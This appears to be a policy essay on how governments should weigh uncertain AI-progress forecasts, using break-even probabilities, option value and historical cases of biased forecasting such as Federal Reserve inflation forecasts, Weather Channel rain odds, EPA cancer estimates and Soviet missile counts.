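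But this excuse weakens as failed warnings accumulate. If the adviser gives sixty unrelated warnings at 5% each, the chance that none comes true is under 5%. Critics could catch The Weather Channel exaggerating small chances of rain because it makes such forecasts every day. AI forecasters make far fewer forecasts, and many depend on the same belief about how soon AI systems will be able to act without human help. If that belief is wrong, sixty warnings can fail together, so they provide much less evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than sixty independent warnings would.

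Also, only people who gave a number beforehand can make this reply. The 2023 extinction statement contains no probability or date, so nobody can show that it overstated the risk or that it was reasonable. Bolton and Katok's results suggest that giving a probability would also have helped protect its credibility, since players lost less faith in probabilities than in flat advice. But players who saw probabilities still responded less after forecasts that had seemed wrong, so giving a number does not fully protect a forecaster.

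### Has trust fallen?

At least one senior official has cited missed predictions to dismiss AI warnings. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because AI had not taken off as rapidly as they predicted. That judgement looks hasty given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast by October 2026. The missed predictions also may not have changed Sacks's mind, since he had other reasons to oppose regulation and may never have believed the warnings.

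Surveys show no sign that American public concern about AI has collapsed. The Pew Research Center found that the share of U.S. adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. But these surveys are weak evidence about credibility, because people can worry about their jobs or fake videos while dismissing scientists' warnings of extinction.

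Legislators' actions may be better evidence. Three years after the extinction statement, Illinois passed its safety law for advanced models with no opposing votes in the House, which would be surprising if such warnings had lost all credibility. But legislators could have supported the bill for other reasons, including the cyber incidents of 2026. To isolate the effect of a false alarm, a pollster would need to ask the same officials how much they trusted a forecaster before and after one of that forecaster's predicted dates passed.

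### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

People get many chances to learn how reliable tornado warnings are. The counties in the study by Lim and colleagues had about 13 warnings each over five years, and people knew within hours whether a tornado had come. A minister may hear only a few serious warnings about AI in a career, and some won't be proved right or wrong until after the minister has left office. Ministers therefore can't learn an AI forecaster's false-alarm ratio from experience, the way villagers or players in a game can. They have to rely on accounts from other people, who may want the forecaster to look bad.

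Unlike a tornado, an AI company can respond to a warning. If it delays a model or fixes a weakness as a result, the harm may never happen, and the successful warning will look like a false alarm. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 probably didn't prevent serious harm, because nothing very bad happened after the full release either. For many AI risks, nobody will be able to check what would have happened without the precaution.

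Finally, in most of these studies one service issues the warnings, so it can change the false-alarm ratio that people experience. But people hear about AI dangers from companies, academics, campaigners and several governments, and may not remember who said what. Suppose an official body issues one in ten of the warnings that ministers hear, and 80% of the others are false alarms. If the body cuts its own false-alarm ratio from 60% to 20%, the overall ratio falls only from 78% to 74%. Unless ministers keep track of the source, the body will miss more real dangers and gain almost no credibility.

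## Is underestimation the worse error?

People who want governments to prepare for fast AI progress often argue that it is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues discuss this argument under the heading "The Asymmetry of Costs". It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems with very dangerous or disruptive capabilities may arrive soon.
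2. If they arrive before governments are ready, the harm will be grave and lasting.
3. Preparation is cheap, and most of it will be useful even if progress is slow.
4. Governments should therefore plan for fast progress.

In support of the view that underestimation is the worse error, Sarma and colleagues point out that a government that starts preparing in the 2020s for AI that arrives in 2050 will at worst have built its testing laboratories and hired its technical staff early, and it can use both in the meantime. Against this view, they cite the opportunity costs and the harm from premature rules. These losses are spread thinly and appear late, so officials tend to give them too little weight. It is easier to identify the officials who failed to prepare for a disaster than those whose rules stopped a company from being founded. Officials may therefore have personal reasons to treat underestimation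 as the worse error, even when underestimating would be better for the public.

### The chance of fast progress

The first premise needs only a modest probability, and most forecasters give it at least that. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree so widely about AI that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. His median date for transformative AI, which would at least double the rate of scientific progress, is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but even he gives more than a 10% chance that it will come after 2050 or never.

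Ord warns ministers against picking whichever date they like just because some experts find it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A 20% chance clearly justifies an evacuation plan, but whether it justifies emptying the town for a year depends on how bad the eruption would be and how much residents would lose by leaving.

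In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and smaller impacts. They argue that forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar events to count and no reliable theory. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

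We can't tell from forecasters' track records which of these numbers to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better, so someone could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

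This objection applies to forecasts of extinction much more than to forecasts of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, though they doubt that benchmarks reveal much about usefulness at work. So most of the criticism doesn't apply to an office that estimates when AI agents will be able to do a week of software work. It becomes serious when someone multiplies that estimate by a guess about how likely such agents are to kill everyone.

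Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect forecasters' estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. Scoring rules may contribute too, because some penalise a forecaster far more for dismissing a risk that materialises than for exaggerating one that doesn't. Under those rules, a forecaster who is unsure of the risk scores best by reporting the mean of the plausible values, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what the forecaster believes.

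A minister who is weighing consequences needs the mean risk estimate rather than the median. If a forecaster thinks the risk of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1%, but the mean, which is the overall probability of the disaster, is about 3.4%. Reporting 3.4% isn't an exaggeration, but nearly all of it comes from the 10% guess, so the minister should ask what evidence supports that guess.

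One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, because a democratic government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before banning open models, but it doesn't apply to hiring testers, which restricts nobody.

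### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending, because people can defend each new precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, come close to accepting this conclusion. They think hardly any amount of money, effort or political capital would be too much to spend on making governments able to regulate AI well. They argue that a 5% chance that a measure helped would justify its cost a thousand times over, even if there were a 95% chance that it wasted money.

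For that to be literally true, a measure that worked would have to be worth 20,000 times its cost. A $1 billion programme would need to bring $20 trillion in benefits. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but Winter and Bullock require only "some positive impact", which could be worth much less.

A measure can also backfire. If it has a 5% chance of preventing a disaster and a 5% chance of causing an equally bad one, its expected benefit is zero, however large the disaster. Higher stakes therefore make it more important to know whether a measure helps or harms. Winter and Bullock accept this and apply their argument only to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. They doubt that restricting AI research in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would continue theirs.

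Precautions can overlap. If a testing laboratory would already prevent 15 units of a 25-unit loss, a licensing system can prevent at most 10 more. If licensing costs 20 units, it isn't worth adding, even if fast progress is certain. Justifying each precaution by the whole 25-unit loss counts the same units more than once.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The comparison fits people who treat extinction as an infinite loss, but not someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of losing billions of lives, a finite risk that would still justify enormous spending. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that even a 1% risk on this scale would have drastic implications, which is why they insist on evidence for that figure.

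### Break-even probabilities

The same forecast can justify one precaution but not another. As with warnings, a measure is worth taking when the probability of fast progress is above the cost-loss ratio, C/L. If the loss is 25 units, a measure that costs 1 unit is worth taking when that probability is above 4%, and a measure that costs 20 units only when it is above 80%. A minister who puts the probability at 30% should take the first measure and reject the second.

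The third premise says that preparation is useful anyway. To include this, let b be the measure's benefit if progress is slow, with a negative b if it does harm. The measure is worth taking when

pL + (1 − p)b > C

which gives a break-even probability of (C − b)/(L − b). The table uses invented numbers, and each measure averts a loss of 25 if progress is fast.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even if it has no effect under slow progress | Benefit under slow progress | Break-even with that benefit |
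|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Worker support | 8 | 32% | 5 | 15% |
| Licensing of advanced models | 20 | 80% | −5 | 83% |

Even if AI progress is slow, testers can examine today's models, and worker support helps people who lose their jobs for reasons other than AI. Licensing gets a negative number under slow progress because it may reduce competition without preventing any disaster. A measure whose benefits under slow progress exceed its cost would be worth taking however likely rapid progress is.

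People who disagree about forecasts may still agree about what to do. If we treat Ord's one in five as the chance of fast progress within five years, Kokotajlo's comparable figure would be more than 50%, although he is forecasting a somewhat different milestone. By the table's numbers, both should fund evaluation capacity and worker support. Kokotajlo would support licensing only if he gave fast progress a chance above 83%.

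People can also agree about the forecast and disagree about licensing. If licensing averted a loss of 200 instead of 25, its break-even probability would fall from 83% to about 12%. People who seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve may therefore be disagreeing about how much loss licensing would prevent.

Sarma and colleagues recommend different assumptions for different policies. They think support for research and talent should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting it is expensive, and that economic policy can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs. For security and safety, they would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too early. That comparison supports early testing, but it doesn't show that every safety policy should assume fast progress.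 In the same chapter, they say that aggressive safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short.

They add that governments can't put off all preparation until job losses appear, because changes to unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work. A ministry might therefore split the 8 units that worker support costs in the table, spending 2 now on a payment system and the other 6 only if AI starts to displace workers. This lowers the break-even probability from 32% to about 11%, if we ignore any benefit under slow progress.

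### Precautions that help in one future and harm in another

The negative benefit of licensing in the table reflects an argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. On this view, the main dangers are people using AI for harmful ends and AI worsening problems such as inequality.

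"AI as Normal Technology" objects most strongly to what it calls nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open models. If an AI system might escape human control, having only a few developers helps because governments can watch them more easily. But if AI is a normal technology, having few developers concentrates power and makes everyone depend on the same models. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many organisations ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could do similar damage. Fewer researchers would also have the access they need to study the models' safety.

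Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models and encouraging competition, but admit that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue these policies cautiously, and want governments to get better at changing course if AI develops in unexpected ways. Compromise is difficult because a government can't both concentrate control of AI and spread it widely.

They prefer to begin with measures that would help in either case, which they call "resilience". These include early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. On cyberattacks, they thought in 2025 that automated tools for finding weaknesses tended to favour defenders, so restricting them would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. If Dave Chismon of the NCSC is right that attackers can now use AI more freely than defenders,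 this part of their case has weakened.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in an essay for the Knight Institute. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces the essay as an account of the downsides of such intervention. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, lists its three objections: extraordinary interventions tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, they fall on people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass normal government processes.

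Waiting for harm before acting makes sense when the first incident is small enough to learn from, but much less sense for an engineered pandemic. Sarma and colleagues suggest responding to what AI systems have been shown to do, rather than acting on predictions or waiting for victims. They argue that a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody has sold or misused it. To respond that early, a government needs access to models before their release and people who know how to test them.

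In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that gives less support to planning for slow capability growth. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues still think that people and organisations will change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than capability will.

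The disagreement is therefore now less about capability than about what happens after a capability arrives. Slow adoption gives workers some time, since an AI system that could do a hospital's paperwork won't displace anyone until the hospital adopts it. It gives much less protection against hackers, who can use a new tool without anyone's permission. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and a forecast of fast capability growth makes their case for it more urgent.

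Some of their critics reach similar policies from the opposite view of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is not normal, since slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if attackers were gaining powerful new tools. The joint article *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes measures that both camps support, including transparency from developers, independent audits, government capacity to track AI progress and a ban on letting AI control critical systems by itself.

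### Option value

A ministry can use a break-even probability to judge whether acting now is better than never acting. But it may be able to wait, learn more and then decide. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem for a government deciding whether to develop a natural area. The government can still develop the area later if it preserves it now, but it may be unable to undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that the government should reduce the expected benefit of an irreversible choice to account for the options it destroys, even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

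The same reasoning applies to a law on AI that costs 10 units and would be very hard to repeal. The law would avert a loss of 25 if progress is fast, which has a 50% chance. Passing it now has an expected net benefit of 12.5 − 10 = 2.5, so it meets the break-even test. But if the ministry waits a year, it will know whether progress is fast and can pass the law only if it is needed. If a law passed a year late would still avert a loss of 20, waiting has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, so the option to wait is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 units.

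If a law passed a year late would avert a loss of only 12, waiting would be worth 1 unit, and the ministry should act now. Acting now and waiting are equally good when the late law averts a loss of 15. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much protection the delay removes, and it is lowest for precautions that take years to build.

Waiting also helps only if the ministry learns something. Suppose it must build a testing laboratory, which costs 1 unit, to find out how fast AI is improving. If it waits without a laboratory, it will know no more next year, and the late law will have an expected net benefit of zero. If it builds the laboratory and then decides, the expected net benefit is 5 − 1 = 4, which is better than passing the law immediately. Evaluation capacity is therefore a good early investment, even for a minister who hopes never to pass the law.

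The effects of inaction can also be irreversible. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. But laws can be nearly as hard to undo. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a badly written federal law might stay in force for years. They use the same reasoning against a 2025 proposal to bar American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. The proposal would have taken away the states' options before Congress had decided on any rules of its own.

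Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues don't say which is worse, in keeping with their policy of making no recommendations.

The dilemma is easier if evidence comes before the harm. Ord thinks that uncertainty about transformative AI probably won't be resolved until it is already happening, when only blunt and hurried responses will be left. If so, waiting for proof has very little option value. Evidence about narrower capabilities can come earlier. The Zero Energy tests, for example, showed what the leading models could do to a company network before open-weight models could do the same, assuming their usual lag.

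### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's strategy is for governments to keep their options open by avoiding heavy regulation of AI for now while quickly becoming able to regulate it well. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions for this will take years to build. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) presented the idea in issue 456 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

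Some of Winter and Bullock's recommendations would take little effort. For example, a reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five AI companies to each send the government roughly one email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers, more government testing and higher pay for technical staff. They concede that audits are more burdensome than reporting, but think good design would keep the burden small.

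They also want legislators to leave important definitions to regulators, who can update them faster. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, but a cost threshold would still have become outdated.

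Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with new powers over AI might use them too soon or against its political opponents. Because of this risk, they leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals, although such powers would be useful in a real emergency. They therefore give a government fewer options than they could, favouring those that are hard to abuse, such as the ability to test a model, and relying on elected politicians to supervise the rest.

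### When cheap measures aren't enough

Low-regret measures are easy to defend, but they may be inadequate if powerful AI arrives soon, which is the scenario that motivates them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, lists several "no regret" actions that are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, including outside testing and better monitoring of the economy. Clark then asks whether these would be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answers "almost certainly not!"

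Governments and companies might then need measures they would regret if progress turned out to be slow. Clark gives three examples. Much stricter security at AI companies would make theft harder but also make work there unpleasant and slow research. Mandatory testing before release would add delays and could provoke a backlash, as SB 1047 did. Dramatic public warnings might persuade policymakers but could also make later warnings less credible or give criminals ideas.

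Clark doesn't say which of these measures to take, and sorting them into "no regret" and "regretful" isn't enough to decide. A measure we would regret under slow progress may still be worth taking if fast progress is likely enough and the measure would avert enough harm. Sarma and colleagues face a similar problem. They admit that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and they suggest starting at once with whatever can be done quickly.

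Ord recommends hedging, which means giving the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much of it, and neglect projects that take five years or more. For example, a book takes about five years to have much influence. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book still has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. For these specialists, underestimating how long they have may be the worse mistake.

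Planning for fast progress can also speed it up. In a LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter doubted that work aimed at short timelines does little harm if timelines are long. The commenter argued that AI companies tell themselves powerful AI may be coming soon, so they should be among the first to build it, and then they push the technology forward. A government that expects fast progress could make the same mistake by paying its own companies to race, though hiring testers carries much less of this risk.

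## Institutions whose forecasts have leaned one way

Some institutions published forecasts that erred mostly in one direction for years, so researchers can study the consequences. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, predicted too much inflation for almost twenty years, and The Weather Channel predicted too much rain. American environmental regulators deliberately overestimated cancer risks as a precaution. American intelligence agencies have erred in both directions, more than once overestimating a country's weapons after underestimating them.

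### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Before each interest-rate meeting, Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation in a document long known as the Green Book, which the public sees about five years later. *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005) compared the forecasts with actual inflation between 1968 and 1998.

Federal Reserve staff tended to predict too little inflation until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and too much afterwards. Under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, the forecasts were about half a percentage point too high, so a forecast of 3% should have been read as about 2.5%. Earlier researchers missed this because they averaged the errors over the whole period up to 1991, and the low forecasts of the 1970s cancelled out the high ones of the 1980s.

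If errors in both directions cost the same, the staff were wasting information, because they could have improved their forecasts simply by subtracting half a point. Capistrán Carmona asks instead what costs would have made the forecasts sensible. The method gives squared errors unequal weights, as in the 36-month example: φ where the forecast was too low and 1 − φ where it was too high. The cheapest forecast balances the weighted errors, so a forecaster's record implies a cost ratio:

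φ / (1 − φ) = average excess / average shortfall

The shortfall is the number of points by which a forecast was too low, and the excess is the number by which it was too high. Each is zero if the forecast didn't miss in that direction.

Suppose inflation forecasts are one point too high in eight of ten quarters and one point too low in the other two. The implied ratio is 8/2, so the forecaster behaves as if predicting too little inflation were four times as bad as predicting too much.

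For the 76 quarters from Volcker's appointment to mid-1998, Capistrán Carmona estimates φ at 0.80, which means the loss from predicting too little inflation was four times the loss from predicting too much. For the years before Volcker, the estimate is 0.25, which means the loss from predicting too little was only a third of the loss from predicting too much. The pre-Volcker estimate is based on 41 observations and could be far off.

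These ratios fit the usual account, in which the Federal Reserve tolerated inflation in the 1970s and then fought it hard. They would also have affected the economy, because in Capistrán Carmona's model a central bank that fears high inflation more than low inflation sets interest rates a little higher than a neutral one would, and inflation then averages slightly below the bank's target.

### Caution or surprise?

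The formula gives a cost ratio for almost any lopsided record, including a bad forecaster's. The ratio of four therefore mostly restates the half-point bias, and it isn't enough by itself to show that the staff were being cautious.

Capistrán Carmona therefore added a harder test. If the staff really had these costs and used their information well, the same ratio should still fit after accounting for what they knew at the time, such as private forecasts and their own past errors. It did, but in simulations the test missed some irrational forecasters when it had 100 observations and the costs were very unequal. It did much better with 500. Testing several forecast horizons together partly made up for the shortage of data. Forecasts for the current quarter implied a different ratio, and the final estimates exclude them.

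The journal version, *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008), is more tentative. It says that the forecasts "seem" to have been biased and that the results "suggest" unequal costs.

The staff may just have been surprised. *Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) describes research attributing the low forecasts of the 1970s to unpredictable oil shocks and the high forecasts of the 1980s to Volcker's success in lowering inflation. Capistrán Carmona counters that a bias caused by surprise should fade as forecasters learn, but this one lasted about twenty years.

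That is a reasonable reply, but Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, found that many private forecasters also switched from predicting too little inflation to predicting too much around 1982. Volcker's appointment may have changed which errors the Federal Reserve most wanted to avoid, but it is hard to see why it would reverse the costs of error for a commercial bank's economist. Capistrán and Timmermann conclude that unequal costs alone can't explain the switch. Some of the Federal Reserve's bias probably had the same cause as the private forecasters' bias.

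Whether or not the staff biased their forecasts deliberately, outsiders who wanted the expected rate of inflation had to correct for the bias themselves. Subtracting half a point works only on average, because a cautious forecaster should bias the forecast more when inflation is less certain. The right correction also depends on the period. In the late 1970s the staff's one-year forecasts were about 0.9 points too low. Someone who kept adding 0.9 points after 1979 would have been almost 1.5 points too high, and would have had to wait five years for the documents that revealed the mistake.

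A forecaster whose errors lean one way can still be more accurate than an unbiased forecaster who knows less. Binder and Sekkel report that in an influential study from 2000, the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts had average squared errors about 25% smaller than those of commercial forecasters.

Some central bank forecasts have also leaned in a direction that is hard to explain as caution. According to Binder and Sekkel, the European Central Bank's long-term growth projections were persistently too high from 1999 to 2018. A bank that feared recessions more than booms would have had reason to project too little growth.

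### The Weather Channel's chance of rain

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23%, but it rained 18% of the time. The gap was largest between April and September, at almost nine percentage points. Forecasts between 40% and 90% for the same day and the next few days were mostly reliable, so the exaggeration was concentrated in forecasts of a low chance of rain.

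A broadcaster has an obvious reason to lean this way. People who get soaked on a day with a 5% chance of rain blame the forecaster, while people who carry an umbrella for nothing soon forget it. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) quotes Bruce Rose, a senior meteorologist at the company, as saying it would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts were unbiased.

Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggest another explanation. The company's meteorologists adjusted the probability indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then changed the numbers to match. It counted anything up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all probabilities in that range much the same. Both explanations may be true, since a company that gets few complaints about exaggerated small risks has little reason to fix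 the software that produces them.

The bias suits people who hate getting wet, but it can cost other people money. If a market trader can cover a stall for £10, and rain would otherwise ruin £100 of goods, the cover is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%. A trader who sees a forecast of 20% therefore pays for it. Over a hundred such days the covers cost £1,000, but rain would have ruined only about £550 of goods. An accurate forecast would have let both the trader and the person who hates getting wet make the right choice.

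*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts from 734 weather stations between 2008 and 2010. It compared The Weather Channel with the government's National Weather Service and another private company. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for the warmer months were less than one percentage point too high on average, down from more than six points in the first study. In the colder months they were about three points too high.

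The National Weather Service leaned the other way, with next-day forecasts two to three points too low and three-day forecasts five to six points too low. Some of this comes from the agency's practice of leaving out 0% chances and usually 10% chances too. Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero, as most readers probably would.

Even so, the government forecasts were more useful than The Weather Channel's. In the colder months, their squared error was 47% lower than that of a forecaster who always gave the average chance of rain, compared with 42% lower for The Weather Channel. In the warmer months, the figures were 36% and 33%. The Weather Channel had to forecast slightly further ahead in the western states, but it also did worse in the Northeast, where both forecast equally far ahead.

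The Weather Channel also avoided forecasts of 50% because it thought people would assume the forecaster didn't know. But it rains only about one time in five, so a 50% forecast means rain is much more likely than usual. Eight days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance more often than any other number, and its forecasts at that range were worse than quoting the average chance of rain.

### Cautious assumptions about cancer

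The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) openly leaned towards caution. In its 1986 cancer guidelines, it told its scientists to estimate a "plausible upper bound" for a chemical's risk rather than the most likely figure. The EPA reasoned that approving a chemical that causes cancer is worse than restricting a harmless one.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes the assumptions behind such an estimate. The scientists often assumed that a plant ran at full capacity. To calculate the highest individual risk, they imagined someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They then estimated the effect of a tiny dose on a person, usually from experiments that gave animals enormous doses. Their model assumed that even one molecule could cause cancer, and it often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models did. They used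 data from the most sensitive species tested and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. Converting doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight raised the estimate another thirteenfold.

Each of these assumptions is defensible alone, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the scientists double the expected value of each, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two values for each of three factors and got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. The EPA's usual procedure would have produced the highest of these estimates. Officials who asked for a cautious estimate could not easily tell how cautious it was.

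Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that uneven exaggeration makes regulators choose the wrong targets, and so may leave the public less safe. This concerns them more than the extra spending. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B. If scientists overestimate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who then bans B may push manufacturers towards A. Cautious assumptions cause this error because they exaggerate most where scientists know least. There is little room to exaggerate deaths from car crashes, for example, because people count them.

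Uneven bias in risk estimates nearly affected a decision in 1985, when the EPA was considering whether to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Its analysts expected the cut to keep 150,000 children below potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had based its benzene estimate on workers who breathed concentrations more than a thousand times higher than the public did. Its lead estimate covered only harm that researchers had observed near ordinary levels, and the figure for deaths left out women and non-white men because the best data didn't cover them. The EPA was therefore comparing an exaggerated benzene risk with a lead risk it had probably understated. It went ahead with the lead rule, partly because the benzene risk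 looked small even when exaggerated.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that scientists report the expected risk. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes ten, the expected number is 1.9, while the most likely number is one and the cautious estimate is ten. Officials who think cancer is an especially bad way to die can give each case more weight when they decide what to do, without changing the estimated number of cases. Officials may also take expected values more seriously, because some start discounting estimates by guesswork once they learn that scientists inflate every figure.

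Defenders of the EPA's approach also had a case, because some people are more sensitive than average, and a risk estimate that looks exaggerated for the public as a whole may be about right for them. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency disputed Congress's view that risk experts are too cautious. But Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported that every reassessment of a chemical proposed by then, including those for arsenic and dioxin, would have lowered the official risk estimate, generally about tenfold. In 1988, two years after issuing its guidelines, the EPA decided to rewrite them.

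### The British Treasury's correction for optimism

British officials also adjust estimates in one direction, but for a different reason. People who propose a railway or a hospital tend to expect it to cost less and open sooner than it does. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, introduced an explicit adjustment for this "optimism bias" with the 2003 edition of *The Green Book*, the government's manual for appraising projects. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells officials to base the adjustment on what happened to similar past projects, and gives standard percentages for those who have no better data.

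This adjustment corrects a bias. The consultancy Mott MacDonald had reviewed large public projects and found that the first estimate is usually too low. *Optimism bias*, guidance for the health service in Wales, describes the aim as a better estimate of the likely cost and building time. Planners would no longer need the adjustment if they stopped being optimistic, whereas the EPA would still have its reason for caution even if its scientists had never made a mistake.

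A forecast can show the correction for optimism separately from deliberate caution. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, used past projects to show how much to add to a first estimate for a given chance of staying within budget. For railways, adding 40% gives an even chance, and adding 57% gives an 80% chance. If planners first estimate a line at £100 million, raising the figure to £140 million corrects their optimism. Adding another £17 million is deliberate caution, for a minister who would mind an overspend much more than an underspend. Because the paper's table shows both figures, a reader can accept the correction and reject the caution.

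The Treasury has kept the method, and its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) has two chapters on it. The method depends on having many finished projects to learn from. Britain has built enough roads for officials to measure how wrong the early estimates were, but an office forecasting something new has no such record.

### Counting Soviet missiles

Intelligence agencies have to estimate things that other governments are hiding, and they often learn the truth only years later. American estimates of Soviet nuclear missiles were too high around 1960, too low in the later 1960s and too high again by the 1980s.

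The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the handful the Soviet Union actually had.

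The 1958 figure described how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but it was easy to read as a forecast of how many they would produce. Soviet leaders had decided not to build many of their clumsy first missiles. Self-interest may also have affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy did.

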